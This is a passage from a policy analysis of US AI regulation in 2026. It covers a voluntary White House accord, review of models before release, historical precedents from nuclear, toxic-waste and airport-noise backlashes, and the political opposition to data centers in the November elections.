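The outcome resembles the voluntary agreement over acid at the Torrance refinery. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspection institute, the accord isn't backed by a regulator with the power to shut down a company that won't cooperate.

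### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In a social media post on October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

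Each member keeps the powers of his or her own agency, and the task force adds none.

The accord had no dates for two months, until the task force met the six companies on December 3 and they agreed on some. Each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by December 31, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). There is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will settle their control standards and board reviews in January. The companies may therefore have auditors before they agree on the standards those auditors are supposed to check.

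A company could lawfully ignore all of this, but other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so announcing an audit that never took place would be risky. Enforcement could be more direct in California, where the attorney general can hold a company to the outside audit if the company includes it in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. The company could avoid this by leaving the audit out. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so for developers covered by its law, the accord mostly means starting them sooner.

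### Government review before release

The administration also examines some models before their public release. Hawley said in September that it was testing models "informally" and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". The formal basis for this testing is the June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump had pulled an earlier version on May 21 after reportedly raising concerns. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), called the final order a notable departure from the administration's deregulatory approach.

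Under the order, the government develops classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The two sides can also choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals or banks can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems first.

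The order calls this framework voluntary and says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models, so a company could lawfully decline the review and release its model. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration used one of them, export control, to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. A developer asked to delay a release therefore has to consider whether the government might use such powers if it refuses.

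| Federal action in 2026 | Legal basis | Could a company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release (June 2) | Executive order setting up a voluntary framework | Yes |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 (June 12) | Export-control law, though its use here is open to dispute | No, unless a court blocked the order |
| White House accord (September 29) | None; companies' promises | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 4) | The president's authority to organise the executive branch | Yes, as it has no powers of its own over companies |
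| Auditor deadline (December 31) | None; agreed under the accord | Yes |

The details of the review remain secret. On September 9, 28 groups ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to publish them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accepted that parts might need to stay classified but argued that the process could give the government power over what the public gets to use. They also feared that a framework shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the review with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish their criteria and leave records that courts can eventually examine.

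The companies themselves have a good reason to prefer a statute. The Senate draft would have let a developer go to federal court if the government blocked its model, whereas a developer that delays a model after a quiet request has no decision to challenge.

### Why Congress passed nothing

People give several explanations for the failure, and the order of events helps to sort them.

The voluntary accord can't have caused the stall by itself, because Everett and Gold reported the standstill hours before the signing. The expectation of a deal may have contributed, though. Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and Trump were "summoning" the companies to the White House, which gave hesitant Republicans a reason to wait. The accord probably matters more now, because opponents of a law can point to its auditors and deadlines and ask what a statute would add.

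**Presidential opposition** doesn't explain the first signs of trouble either. Cantwell made her objections public five days before Trump's "hoax" post, and Thune and Cruz kept working on the bill after it. But Trump's opposition made success much less likely, because Republican senators would have had to take a difficult vote on a bill that the speaker didn't want and the president might veto. Cruz blamed disagreement between the parties, though he may have said so to avoid blaming the president.

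The calendar explains why there was no law before the election. It less convincingly explains the whole failure, because members were in Washington for part of the summer and came back in November. A full calendar mostly hurts bills that members haven't agreed on, and Congress has used this lame-duck session to negotiate a compromise on aviation safety that may pass within weeks.

**Preemption**, like the dispute over testing, was an obstacle to agreement. Cruz and Thune needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, but many Democratic senators and most of the advocacy groups campaigning for a law would not give up state laws for a weaker federal one. The disagreement over preemption also hurt the bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which at that point would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

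The lack of visible victims made all of these obstacles harder to overcome. Public fear after September 11 pushed Congress to settle its dispute over airport screeners within ten weeks. In September 2026, Congress could leave for six weeks without facing any bereaved families. Victims don't guarantee a law, as the long wait for the GUARD Act on children's chatbots shows, but they make it harder for Congress to delay. The bill most likely stalled because the senators had an ordinary disagreement about states and testing, and nothing that happened over the summer frightened them enough to settle it.

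### Did the episode prepare the bills of December?

A more hopeful reading, in Kingdon's terms, is that the incidents and warnings opened the agenda window but not the decision window. Before September, the idea that Washington might block an American company's model came mostly from safety advocates. That month, the Senate majority leader was negotiating a bill that would have allowed it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also privately asked his party's leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House, which they have since done.

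The three major bills before Congress in early December lend this reading some support. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models, as the September draft would have, and that none would override stronger state laws. One of them is a revised version of Trahan's bill, which in September would have overridden state laws. The revision drops that provision, which had most divided people who wanted a law.

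The summer's incidents only partly explain the proposals. Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and the November elections put Democrats in a stronger position to resist preemption, regardless of what AI agents had done in July. The incidents probably made the proposals stronger and more numerous, which is roughly what one would expect from a near miss, given the research on policy windows. They have not yet led to a federal rule that AI companies must obey.

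## Public backlash as a cause of regulation: nuclear plants, toxic waste and airport noise

In the 1970s and 1980s, Americans organised against nuclear plants, toxic dumps and noisy airports, and all three campaigns changed the law. The campaigns were much better at stopping a facility, or getting one cleaned up, than at changing how an industry used its technology. This matters for AI because much of the organised opposition to it is directed at data centers.

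### What counts as a backlash

Unfavourable opinion becomes a backlash when people act on it and politicians or companies lose something as a result, such as votes, money or time. Both differ from salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters. Someone may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then vote entirely on the price of groceries. A salient issue can also divide voters evenly, in which case a politician gains little by taking a side.

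Local opposition to one site can be fierce without spreading. People who defeat a plant in their own county may not mind if the company builds it two counties away. A national movement connects local groups, recruits people who live far from any site, and asks for a rule that applies everywhere.

Even a large protest movement can fail to change policy. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest*, analysed the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995 and found that they had little if any effect on policy. Protest seemed to work only when combined with political allies and favourable public opinion. The study period starts a year after the antinuclear movement's most important state law, so the results may understate what that movement achieved.

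### How opposition turns into law

Public backlash leads to regulation most simply when voters remove a politician from office. In 1978 New Hampshire's governor, Meldrim Thomson, lost re-election after supporting charges on electricity bills for the Seabrook nuclear plant, which was years from producing power. His successor, Hugh Gallen, signed a ban on such charges the next year.

Opponents can also block a project. Delay is expensive for a company that has borrowed to build, so it may accept a rule it dislikes in return for permission to go ahead. Protest can hurt a company's dealings with its regulators too. *The impact of social activism on corporate nonmarket performance*, a study of electric utilities with nuclear plants between 1970 and 1995, found that regulators were less favourable to rate increases for utilities that protesters had targeted.

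If enough states and cities pass their own rules, the industry may ask Congress to replace them with a single federal rule. This gives opponents bargaining power, though Congress may override the state and city rules with a weaker one.

Lawsuits can delay a project, win damages or confirm that a state has the power to act. Companies also sue, and the losing side often turns to the legislature.

### A ballot measure that lost and a law that passed

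The antinuclear movement grew out of fights over particular plants, including Seabrook in New Hampshire and Diablo Canyon in California. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, activists had to learn enough engineering and regulatory law to challenge the industry's experts, and any safety culture the industry had began with the activists.

In 1976 opponents of nuclear power in California got Proposition 15 onto the June ballot. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), its two main conditions were that the federal government lift its $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident, and that two-thirds of the state legislature find that reactor safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. If either condition was not met, existing plants would have had to cut their output in stages, and nuclear power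 in the state could have ended by June 1987.

Utilities and manufacturers had $7 million to fight California's Proposition 15, while its supporters had $1 million. Voters rejected it by two to one. Pacific Gas and Electric's own analysis, *California's Proposition 15*, concluded that voters found the measure too drastic. Money probably wasn't the only reason it lost, since RAND's *Evaluating nuclear power* found that two-thirds of the public supported further nuclear development through 1978.

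Six days before the vote on Proposition 15, the legislature passed three milder bills. The most important barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing used fuel, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. All three exempted existing plants. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the bills may have persuaded undecided voters that they didn't need the proposition.

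The federal government still has no permanent repository for this waste, so the milder law has worked much like a ban on new plants. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) counts half a dozen bills from the past twenty years meant to get around it. The timing strongly suggests that legislators acted because of Proposition 15, though this is hard to prove. If so, the movement got its law with only about a third of voters behind it, because legislators preferred a limited concession to the risk of a drastic measure passing.

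### What the Supreme Court allowed states to do

Pacific Gas and Electric sued, arguing that federal law preempted California's moratorium. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium. The Court held that the federal government has complete control over radiation safety, but that states keep their traditional authority over land use and over economic questions, such as whether they need more electricity and which kinds of plant to build. It accepted California's argument that the moratorium's purpose was economic, because a utility with nowhere to send its waste could face unpredictable costs. The result surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983).

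The campaign for Proposition 15 had been largely about safety, so the distinction was somewhat artificial. It also meant that a state like California could refuse every new reactor on economic grounds but couldn't order a reactor's owner to install a better emergency cooling system.

Congress could divide power over AI in the same way. If a federal law gave one agency sole authority over testing frontier models but left land use and electricity to the states, a state could reject every data center and still have no say in how developers tested the models its residents used.

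### How Long Island closed a finished reactor

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) began planning the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1965, with an original budget of about $75 million. When it finished the plant in 1984, the cost had passed $5 billion. Suffolk County had cooperated with the company for 12 years. But after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each plant to have an emergency plan for the people living nearby, and relied on local officials to help write and test the plan.

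In February 1983 the county legislature resolved that no emergency plan could protect its residents and stopped work on one. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to escape. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO wrote its own plan, but the county refused to take part in the required exercise, according to a White House memo (Roberts 1986, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*).

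The company now had a finished reactor it couldn't run and debts it had to keep paying, and it was increasingly unpopular. A storm in 1985 left parts of eastern Long Island without electricity for up to two weeks, according to Long Island Press. The state then gave itself the power to take over LILCO by eminent domain, the compulsory purchase of private property. This let it threaten to buy the company, although federal preemption kept it from regulating the reactor's safety. RiverheadLOCAL's *Closing aged dangerous Indian Point nuclear plants will spur green energy* (2017), a column by an opponent of nuclear power, describes the takeover power as a deliberate way around that preemption.

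The NRC wanted to relax its emergency-planning rule, but the 1986 Chernobyl accident made that harder (Resources for the Future, *High costs, lower demand plague US nuclear industry*). In late 1987 the agency let utilities write their own plans on the assumption that local officials would help in a real emergency, which removed the county's effective veto. In May 1988, LILCO nevertheless agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 in return for several years of rate increases (Los Angeles Times, *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*).

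LILCO and the state had to renegotiate that deal. In April 1989 the NRC voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power, the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported. But LILCO had signed the new agreement six weeks earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *All Dressed Up and No Place to Glow*, and the company formally gave up the plant that June. Customers paid a 3% surcharge for 30 years to cover the debt, Westfair Online reported.

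Richard Kessel, who fought the Shoreham plant and later ran the state's Long Island Power Authority, told Long Island Press that it would have operated commercially without the state's deal. That seems right. The emergency-planning rules let opponents delay the plant for years while LILCO's finances got worse, but the rules didn't close it by themselves.

The first settlement was a poor prototype for opponents of other plants, though the Los Angeles Times had called it one. The NRC had changed its rule largely because of Shoreham, and in 1990 it licensed Seabrook even though neighbouring Massachusetts had refused to help plan an evacuation. Long Island's opponents closed one reactor, but the rule change left local governments elsewhere with less influence over licensing.

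### Protest, cost and falling demand

American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the late 2000s. Opponents of nuclear power played a smaller part in this than both they and its supporters often claim.

Forty percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident, according to Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported in 1989 that the 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed raised inflation and interest rates and sharply lowered forecasts of electricity demand. Utilities had ordered reactors to meet demand that was no longer expected. Devanney, in *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, argues that rising costs had already made new reactors uneconomic by 1975, before mass protest began.

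In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, another research body serving Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* that no electric utility would seriously consider a new reactor. It listed growing public opposition as a financial risk, along with uncertain demand, very high construction costs, operating problems and increasing regulation.

These causes are difficult to separate because protest can raise costs. Opponents demanded stricter rules, some of which required utilities to rebuild parts of unfinished plants, and hearings could delay a licence. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 12% interest would owe about $1.4 billion after three more years without income. But utilities also delayed plants when demand fell or they couldn't raise money, so protesters weren't responsible for all of the extra interest.

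Most likely, protest finished off some plants that were already in financial trouble and seldom stopped one that a utility badly needed and could afford. Shoreham fits this pattern, since LILCO was close to bankruptcy. The same amount of protest would probably achieve less against an industry with fast-growing demand and plenty of money.

### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Complaints about a toxic waste site from residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, helped bring about a national law. From 1942 to 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company buried 21,800 tons of toxic waste in an abandoned canal there, then sold the land to the school board for $1. Two schools and hundreds of homes were later built in the area. By 1976 residents were finding chemical waste in their basements, according to the Levin Center's *Love Canal* (2022).

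In August 1978 Lois Gibbs, whose son had become seriously ill, organised a homeowners' association that eventually represented more than 90% of the area's residents. That month President Carter declared an emergency and paid to move the 239 families closest to the dump. At least 700 other families didn't qualify, and most couldn't afford to leave. The association gave journalists tours of the neighbourhood and delivered a coffin to the governor's office, according to PBS.

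In May 1980 somebody leaked a study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that seemed to show chromosome damage among residents. Angry residents held two EPA officials captive for several hours. Carter declared a second emergency the same week, and Congress eventually provided money to buy the homes of the remaining families who wanted to move. This episode was one of the campaign's most effective moments, but the EPA admitted to Congress that the study had no scientific basis.

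The government could have moved every family without a national law, but Congress passed one because it found similar dumps elsewhere. A House subcommittee held 13 hearings and heard 106 witnesses. Representatives from 14 states described toxic sites there, and a survey of 53 large chemical companies found several thousand disposal sites. *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (1980)* explains that the main waste law, passed in 1976, covered active sites but not abandoned ones. Many members of Congress could now see that their own voters might be living near a site like Love Canal.

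The EPA credits public alarm about Love Canal with prompting Congress to pass the Superfund law. The bill passed the Senate 78 to 9 and the House 274 to 94, and Carter signed it on December 11, 1980, five weeks after losing the presidential election. It created a $1.6 billion clean-up fund, 86% of it from taxes on chemical companies, and required the EPA to list at least 400 priority sites. Companies also had to disclose where they had dumped hazardous waste.

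Love Canal was partly a crisis, because the residents had already suffered harm. But the chemicals had leaked for decades, and no single day's events would have made the national news, so the residents had to create the urgency that a plane crash creates on its own.

Superfund mostly dealt with waste that companies had already dumped. It gave them a financial reason to be more careful in future, but it didn't regulate which chemicals a factory could make or how it had to prevent leaks. Congress tightened the rules on new waste in 1984, and the main federal rules on preventing chemical accidents came only after Bhopal. Even the clean-up programme lost some of its support when the tax on industry lapsed in 1995, and Congress didn't fully revive the tax until 2022.

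### Airport noise and the trade of 1990

The fight over airport noise did lead to a national rule on the technology itself. Cities first tried to limit flights by ordinance. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down one of these ordinances because Congress had given federal agencies control over aircraft noise. But cities and counties that owned their airports could still set some conditions, and many did.

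Residents near John Wayne Airport in Orange County, California, sued to stop it from expanding. A 1985 settlement let the airport grow but required it to exclude the noisiest jets and stop departures between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. By 1990 there were about 400 separate noise rules around the country, according to a Transportation Department estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *New Federal Noise Policy Won't Apply to Airport* (1990).

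Major airlines and the transportation secretary, Samuel Skinner, wanted one national policy on airport noise. A House subcommittee expected to work on it in 1991, but Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky introduced a bill that the Senate attached to the federal budget (Los Angeles Times, *County's Airport Noise Law Seems Safe for Now*, 1990). Congress passed the Airport Noise and Capacity Act in October 1990 as part of the budget package.

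The act helped residents by requiring airlines to phase out, by the end of 1999, most large jets that failed a noise standard called Stage 3. This affected about 2,270 aircraft, or 55% of the domestic fleet, and Skinner estimated the cost at between $880 million and $4.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Landmark Policy to Curb Airport Noise* (1991). The act also helped airports by letting them charge passengers a new fee to pay for improvements.

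In return, airlines got protection from new local rules. An airport can restrict Stage 3 jets only if every affected airline agrees or the federal government approves. Under the U.S. Code's *National Aviation Noise Policy*, the government can approve a restriction only if it passes six tests, including that it places no unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. An airport that ignores the law loses federal grants and the right to charge the passenger fee.

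By 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration had never approved a mandatory restriction on Stage 3 jets, according to *Federal Airport Noise Regulations and Programs* (Tang, 2021). It had rejected formal applications from Los Angeles and Burbank. Local rules already in place by October 1990 survived, largely because Orange County had lobbied hard for an exemption, but places without a rule by then had mostly lost the chance to adopt one. "We're happy about our own situation in a parochial way," said Barbara Lichman, a member of the county's main anti-noise group, who was angry about what the law did to other communities.

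Jets did get quieter, and Tang reports that the number of Americans exposed to significant aircraft noise fell from 7 million in the 1970s to 430,000 in 2018. But Skinner put the figure at 2.7 million in 1991, before the phase-out began, so more than half of the decline came earlier. Earlier federal noise standards and better engines probably caused much of the decline.

The opposition led to a rule on aircraft because the aircraft themselves bothered people. Quieter jets already made up 45% of the fleet, so Congress could require them without waiting for new technology. The airlines were also willing to pay for relief from hundreds of local rules.

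A similar trade over data centers would probably set national limits on their noise, water and electricity use, and restrict local bans in return. The state frontier AI laws, which companies want Congress to replace, are a closer parallel for rules on the models themselves. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so alike that companies have less to gain from a single federal rule than the airlines did. Companies would have more reason to accept a strong federal standard if states imposed stricter and conflicting requirements.

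## Opposition to data centers, the 2026 elections and rules for AI models

Data centers are large buildings full of computers, and the biggest ones train and run AI models. In 2026 they became the main target of organised opposition to AI in the United States. In November, voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and several states elected governors who had promised to pause construction.

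This opposition can lead to rules on AI models only if it is broad, it affects how people vote, politicians read it as concern about AI itself, and people want rules on models, not just changes to zoning, taxes and electricity prices. The evidence for these conditions gets weaker in roughly that order.

### Why residents object

The complaint about power bills comes from how utilities recover their costs. A large data center may need new power lines and power plants. Unless state regulators make its owner pay for them, the utility can spread the cost across all its customers, including households. If the center later uses less power than its owner forecast, those customers still pay for the lines and plants.

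Many data centers also use a lot of water for cooling, and neighbours can hear the fans and backup generators. Residents of Harwood, a North Dakota town where Applied Digital has a multibillion-dollar project, worried about noise, water, air quality, traffic and losing their small-town character (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Local officials have often signed non-disclosure agreements with developers, so neighbours may not learn which company is behind a project until shortly before the council votes, and this secrecy makes them more suspicious.

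Supporters of data centers point to jobs and tax revenue. Construction employs many people, but a finished data center needs few workers for its size, and states often give up part of the tax revenue to attract one. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers costs close to $3.3 billion, according to research cited by Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans resented hearing there was no money for their schools while the state gave billions to data centers.

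According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of Americans said in March 2026 that they would oppose an AI data center in their area, including 48% who would strongly oppose it. Only 53% would oppose a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Majorities in both parties opposed a data center, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

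In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. Semafor reports that 22% raised quality of life, and about one in five mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself, so only a small minority gave it as a reason.

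Opposition has grown, but probably not as fast as some reports suggest. HotHardware, relaying *The Washington Post*, described a jump from about 47% in late 2025 to roughly 70% in March. Gallup had never asked the question before March, so the earlier figure must come from another poll, and people may have answered a different question. The Pew Research Center asked the same questions twice. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports these shares of adults who called data centers mostly bad for each of the following:

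| | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

These views may not be settled. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported in June that few Americans claimed to know a lot about data centers. Good or bad experiences could still change some minds.

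### From local fights to state moratoriums

Opponents were holding up data center projects well before the midterm elections. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted projects worth $98 billion that were blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. But a developer that loses in one county can apply in the next, which gave campaigners a reason to ask for statewide rules.

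Politicians in both parties responded. In December 2025 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed to bar utilities from charging residents more because of large data centers and to let local governments reject the centers. Two months later, Democratic legislators in New York introduced a bill for a three-year moratorium. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, reported that communities around the country then turned to ballot measures instead.

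The most abrupt change came in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had encouraged data centers to move there, and by August the state had overtaken Virginia in data center growth. On September 21, six weeks before he faced re-election, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also paused their new connections to the power grid until the state completed an energy audit.

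### What voters decided in November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they sided against data centers in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio.

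Several of the Ohio bans apply to any data center that uses more than 25 megawatts, about enough power for 18,000 homes. Meta's planned data center in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, could use up to 56 times as much. Piqua's voters approved a complete ban. They also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's project, according to Stanciuc.

The only exception that day was Harwood, where people voted 325 to 105 against a measure to require an independent technical review and a public hearing for large developments. The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that this was a vote for data centers. The measure would not have affected Applied Digital's existing project.

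By November 13, voters had sided against data centers on 46 of the year's 47 measures, according to McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*), bringing the tally to 46 of 49. The Clarksville vote was on how to finance the project, not whether to allow it. Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban a week later.

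The towns that voted may be fairly typical, even though measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet that favours restrictions, calculated that 77% of the votes on local measures were for limiting data centers. That is close to the 76% of voters in NBC's national exit poll who said they would oppose a data center in their community. However, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine of the 40 defeats for data centers came in non-binding votes.

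Opponents of data centers also won more powerful offices. Georgia's five-member Public Service Commission decides what the state's largest electric utility can charge. Democrats won two seats on it in 2025 after campaigning on power bills. In November they won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock.

Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause data center construction across the state, as does Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Governor Janet Mills in Maine. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, promised a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Ohio's governor-elect also promised one (Mansoor, 2026, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*). Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

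Democrats also won control of both chambers of Congress, including the committee chairs, who can summon witnesses and demand documents. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who proposed the failed moratorium on new reactors after Three Mile Island, said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Congress can use subpoenas to find out what companies knew about a danger, but not to make them follow a safety standard.

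### What $79 million bought

The AI industry spent heavily on the same elections, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

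Two networks with opposite aims supplied the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is a significant backer. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

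The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future had defeated Bores, the author of a frontier AI law, but the seat went to another candidate who wanted AI to be safer. Public First had spent almost twice as much and failed to elect him. The race could frighten legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill, because Bores faced $8 million worth of attacks, but it could also reassure them, because he got even more help and supporting AI safety did the winner no obvious harm. Nobody can say how many votes either side's money moved, because so many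 other things could affect a contested primary.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, where a win is poor evidence that its money helped. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but so did many Republicans without that backing.

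The industry may change its approach. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and money can affect a bill in Congress even if the candidates it backs lose.

### Did data centers decide how people voted?

After Democrats did well in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether voters had been thinking about data centers. In NBC's 2026 exit poll, however, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

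This is the best available evidence that the issue has become important to voters, but the question combined AI with data centers, so it is unclear which one people had in mind. People can also call many issues a major factor in the same vote. Someone who would have voted for a Democrat anyway could truthfully say that data centers mattered to them.

Democrats also did well almost everywhere. Bonatesta reports that they gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and added members in 33 states, and only some of those places had serious fights over data centers. Ruddock, who sympathises with the opponents, acknowledges that one issue rarely decides a statewide race and that voters were also worried about grocery and petrol prices. A better test would compare how far the vote shifted in similar counties with and without a disputed data center.

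The evidence is stronger for local and specialised offices. Piqua's voters removed officials who had supported a specific project, and Georgians elected commissioners whose main job is to set electricity prices. In races for Congress and governor, opposition to data centers probably helped some Democrats who were already having a good year.

But politicians don't wait for this kind of proof. Abbott halted permits because he was afraid of losing, whether or not data centers were the reason he lost. House Republicans spent weeks debating how to respond to the backlash (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). AI regulation therefore depends partly on what politicians think voters are angry about.

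### What the winners promised

Some Democrats see the result as a verdict on AI. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called it "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". But most of the specific promises were about data centers and the resources they use.

| Who or what | Proposal or result | What it would control |
|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures | Bans, moratoriums and zoning rules | Where companies can build |
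| Gina Hinojosa, governor-elect of Texas | Moratorium until new state laws pass | Construction in Texas |
| James Talarico, senator-elect from Texas | End the state sales tax exemption | Taxes on data centers |
| Georgia Public Service Commission | Democratic majority | Electricity prices |
| Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect from Michigan | Local moratorium and federal regulation of the industry | Construction; the federal part is unclear |
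| At least 47 winning candidates for Congress | Federal moratorium | Construction across the country |

The last row comes from More Perfect Union's count, cited in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). In that count, 17 of the 47 had taken seats from Republicans. A federal moratorium would affect AI much more than a county ban, because developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. It could slow the training of larger models while it lasted. But a company could still train a model in its existing data centers, or abroad, and release it without any outside test.

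A moratorium can also be used to bargain for rules on models. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a national one that would last until Congress had passed safeguards for AI itself, which would give companies that needed more computers a reason to accept the safeguards. Hinojosa's moratorium would work similarly, but she wants laws on water, electricity, air and property rights in return. Companies could meet all her conditions without changing how they test their models.

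### The bill on electricity costs

Congress's main response to the backlash was the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to keep the cost of data centers off other people's power bills. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Both were in competitive races, as were many of the bill's Republican co-sponsors, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 52 to 0 in June, and the House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16.

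The bill was much weaker than those votes suggest. It would have required each state to consider, but not to adopt, a standard under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Gold (2026) explains in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* that, under current law, Congress can't force state regulators to follow a federal standard when they set electricity prices. The bill would also have written into law parts of a voluntary White House pledge that more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had signed, but it would not in itself have bound any AI company.

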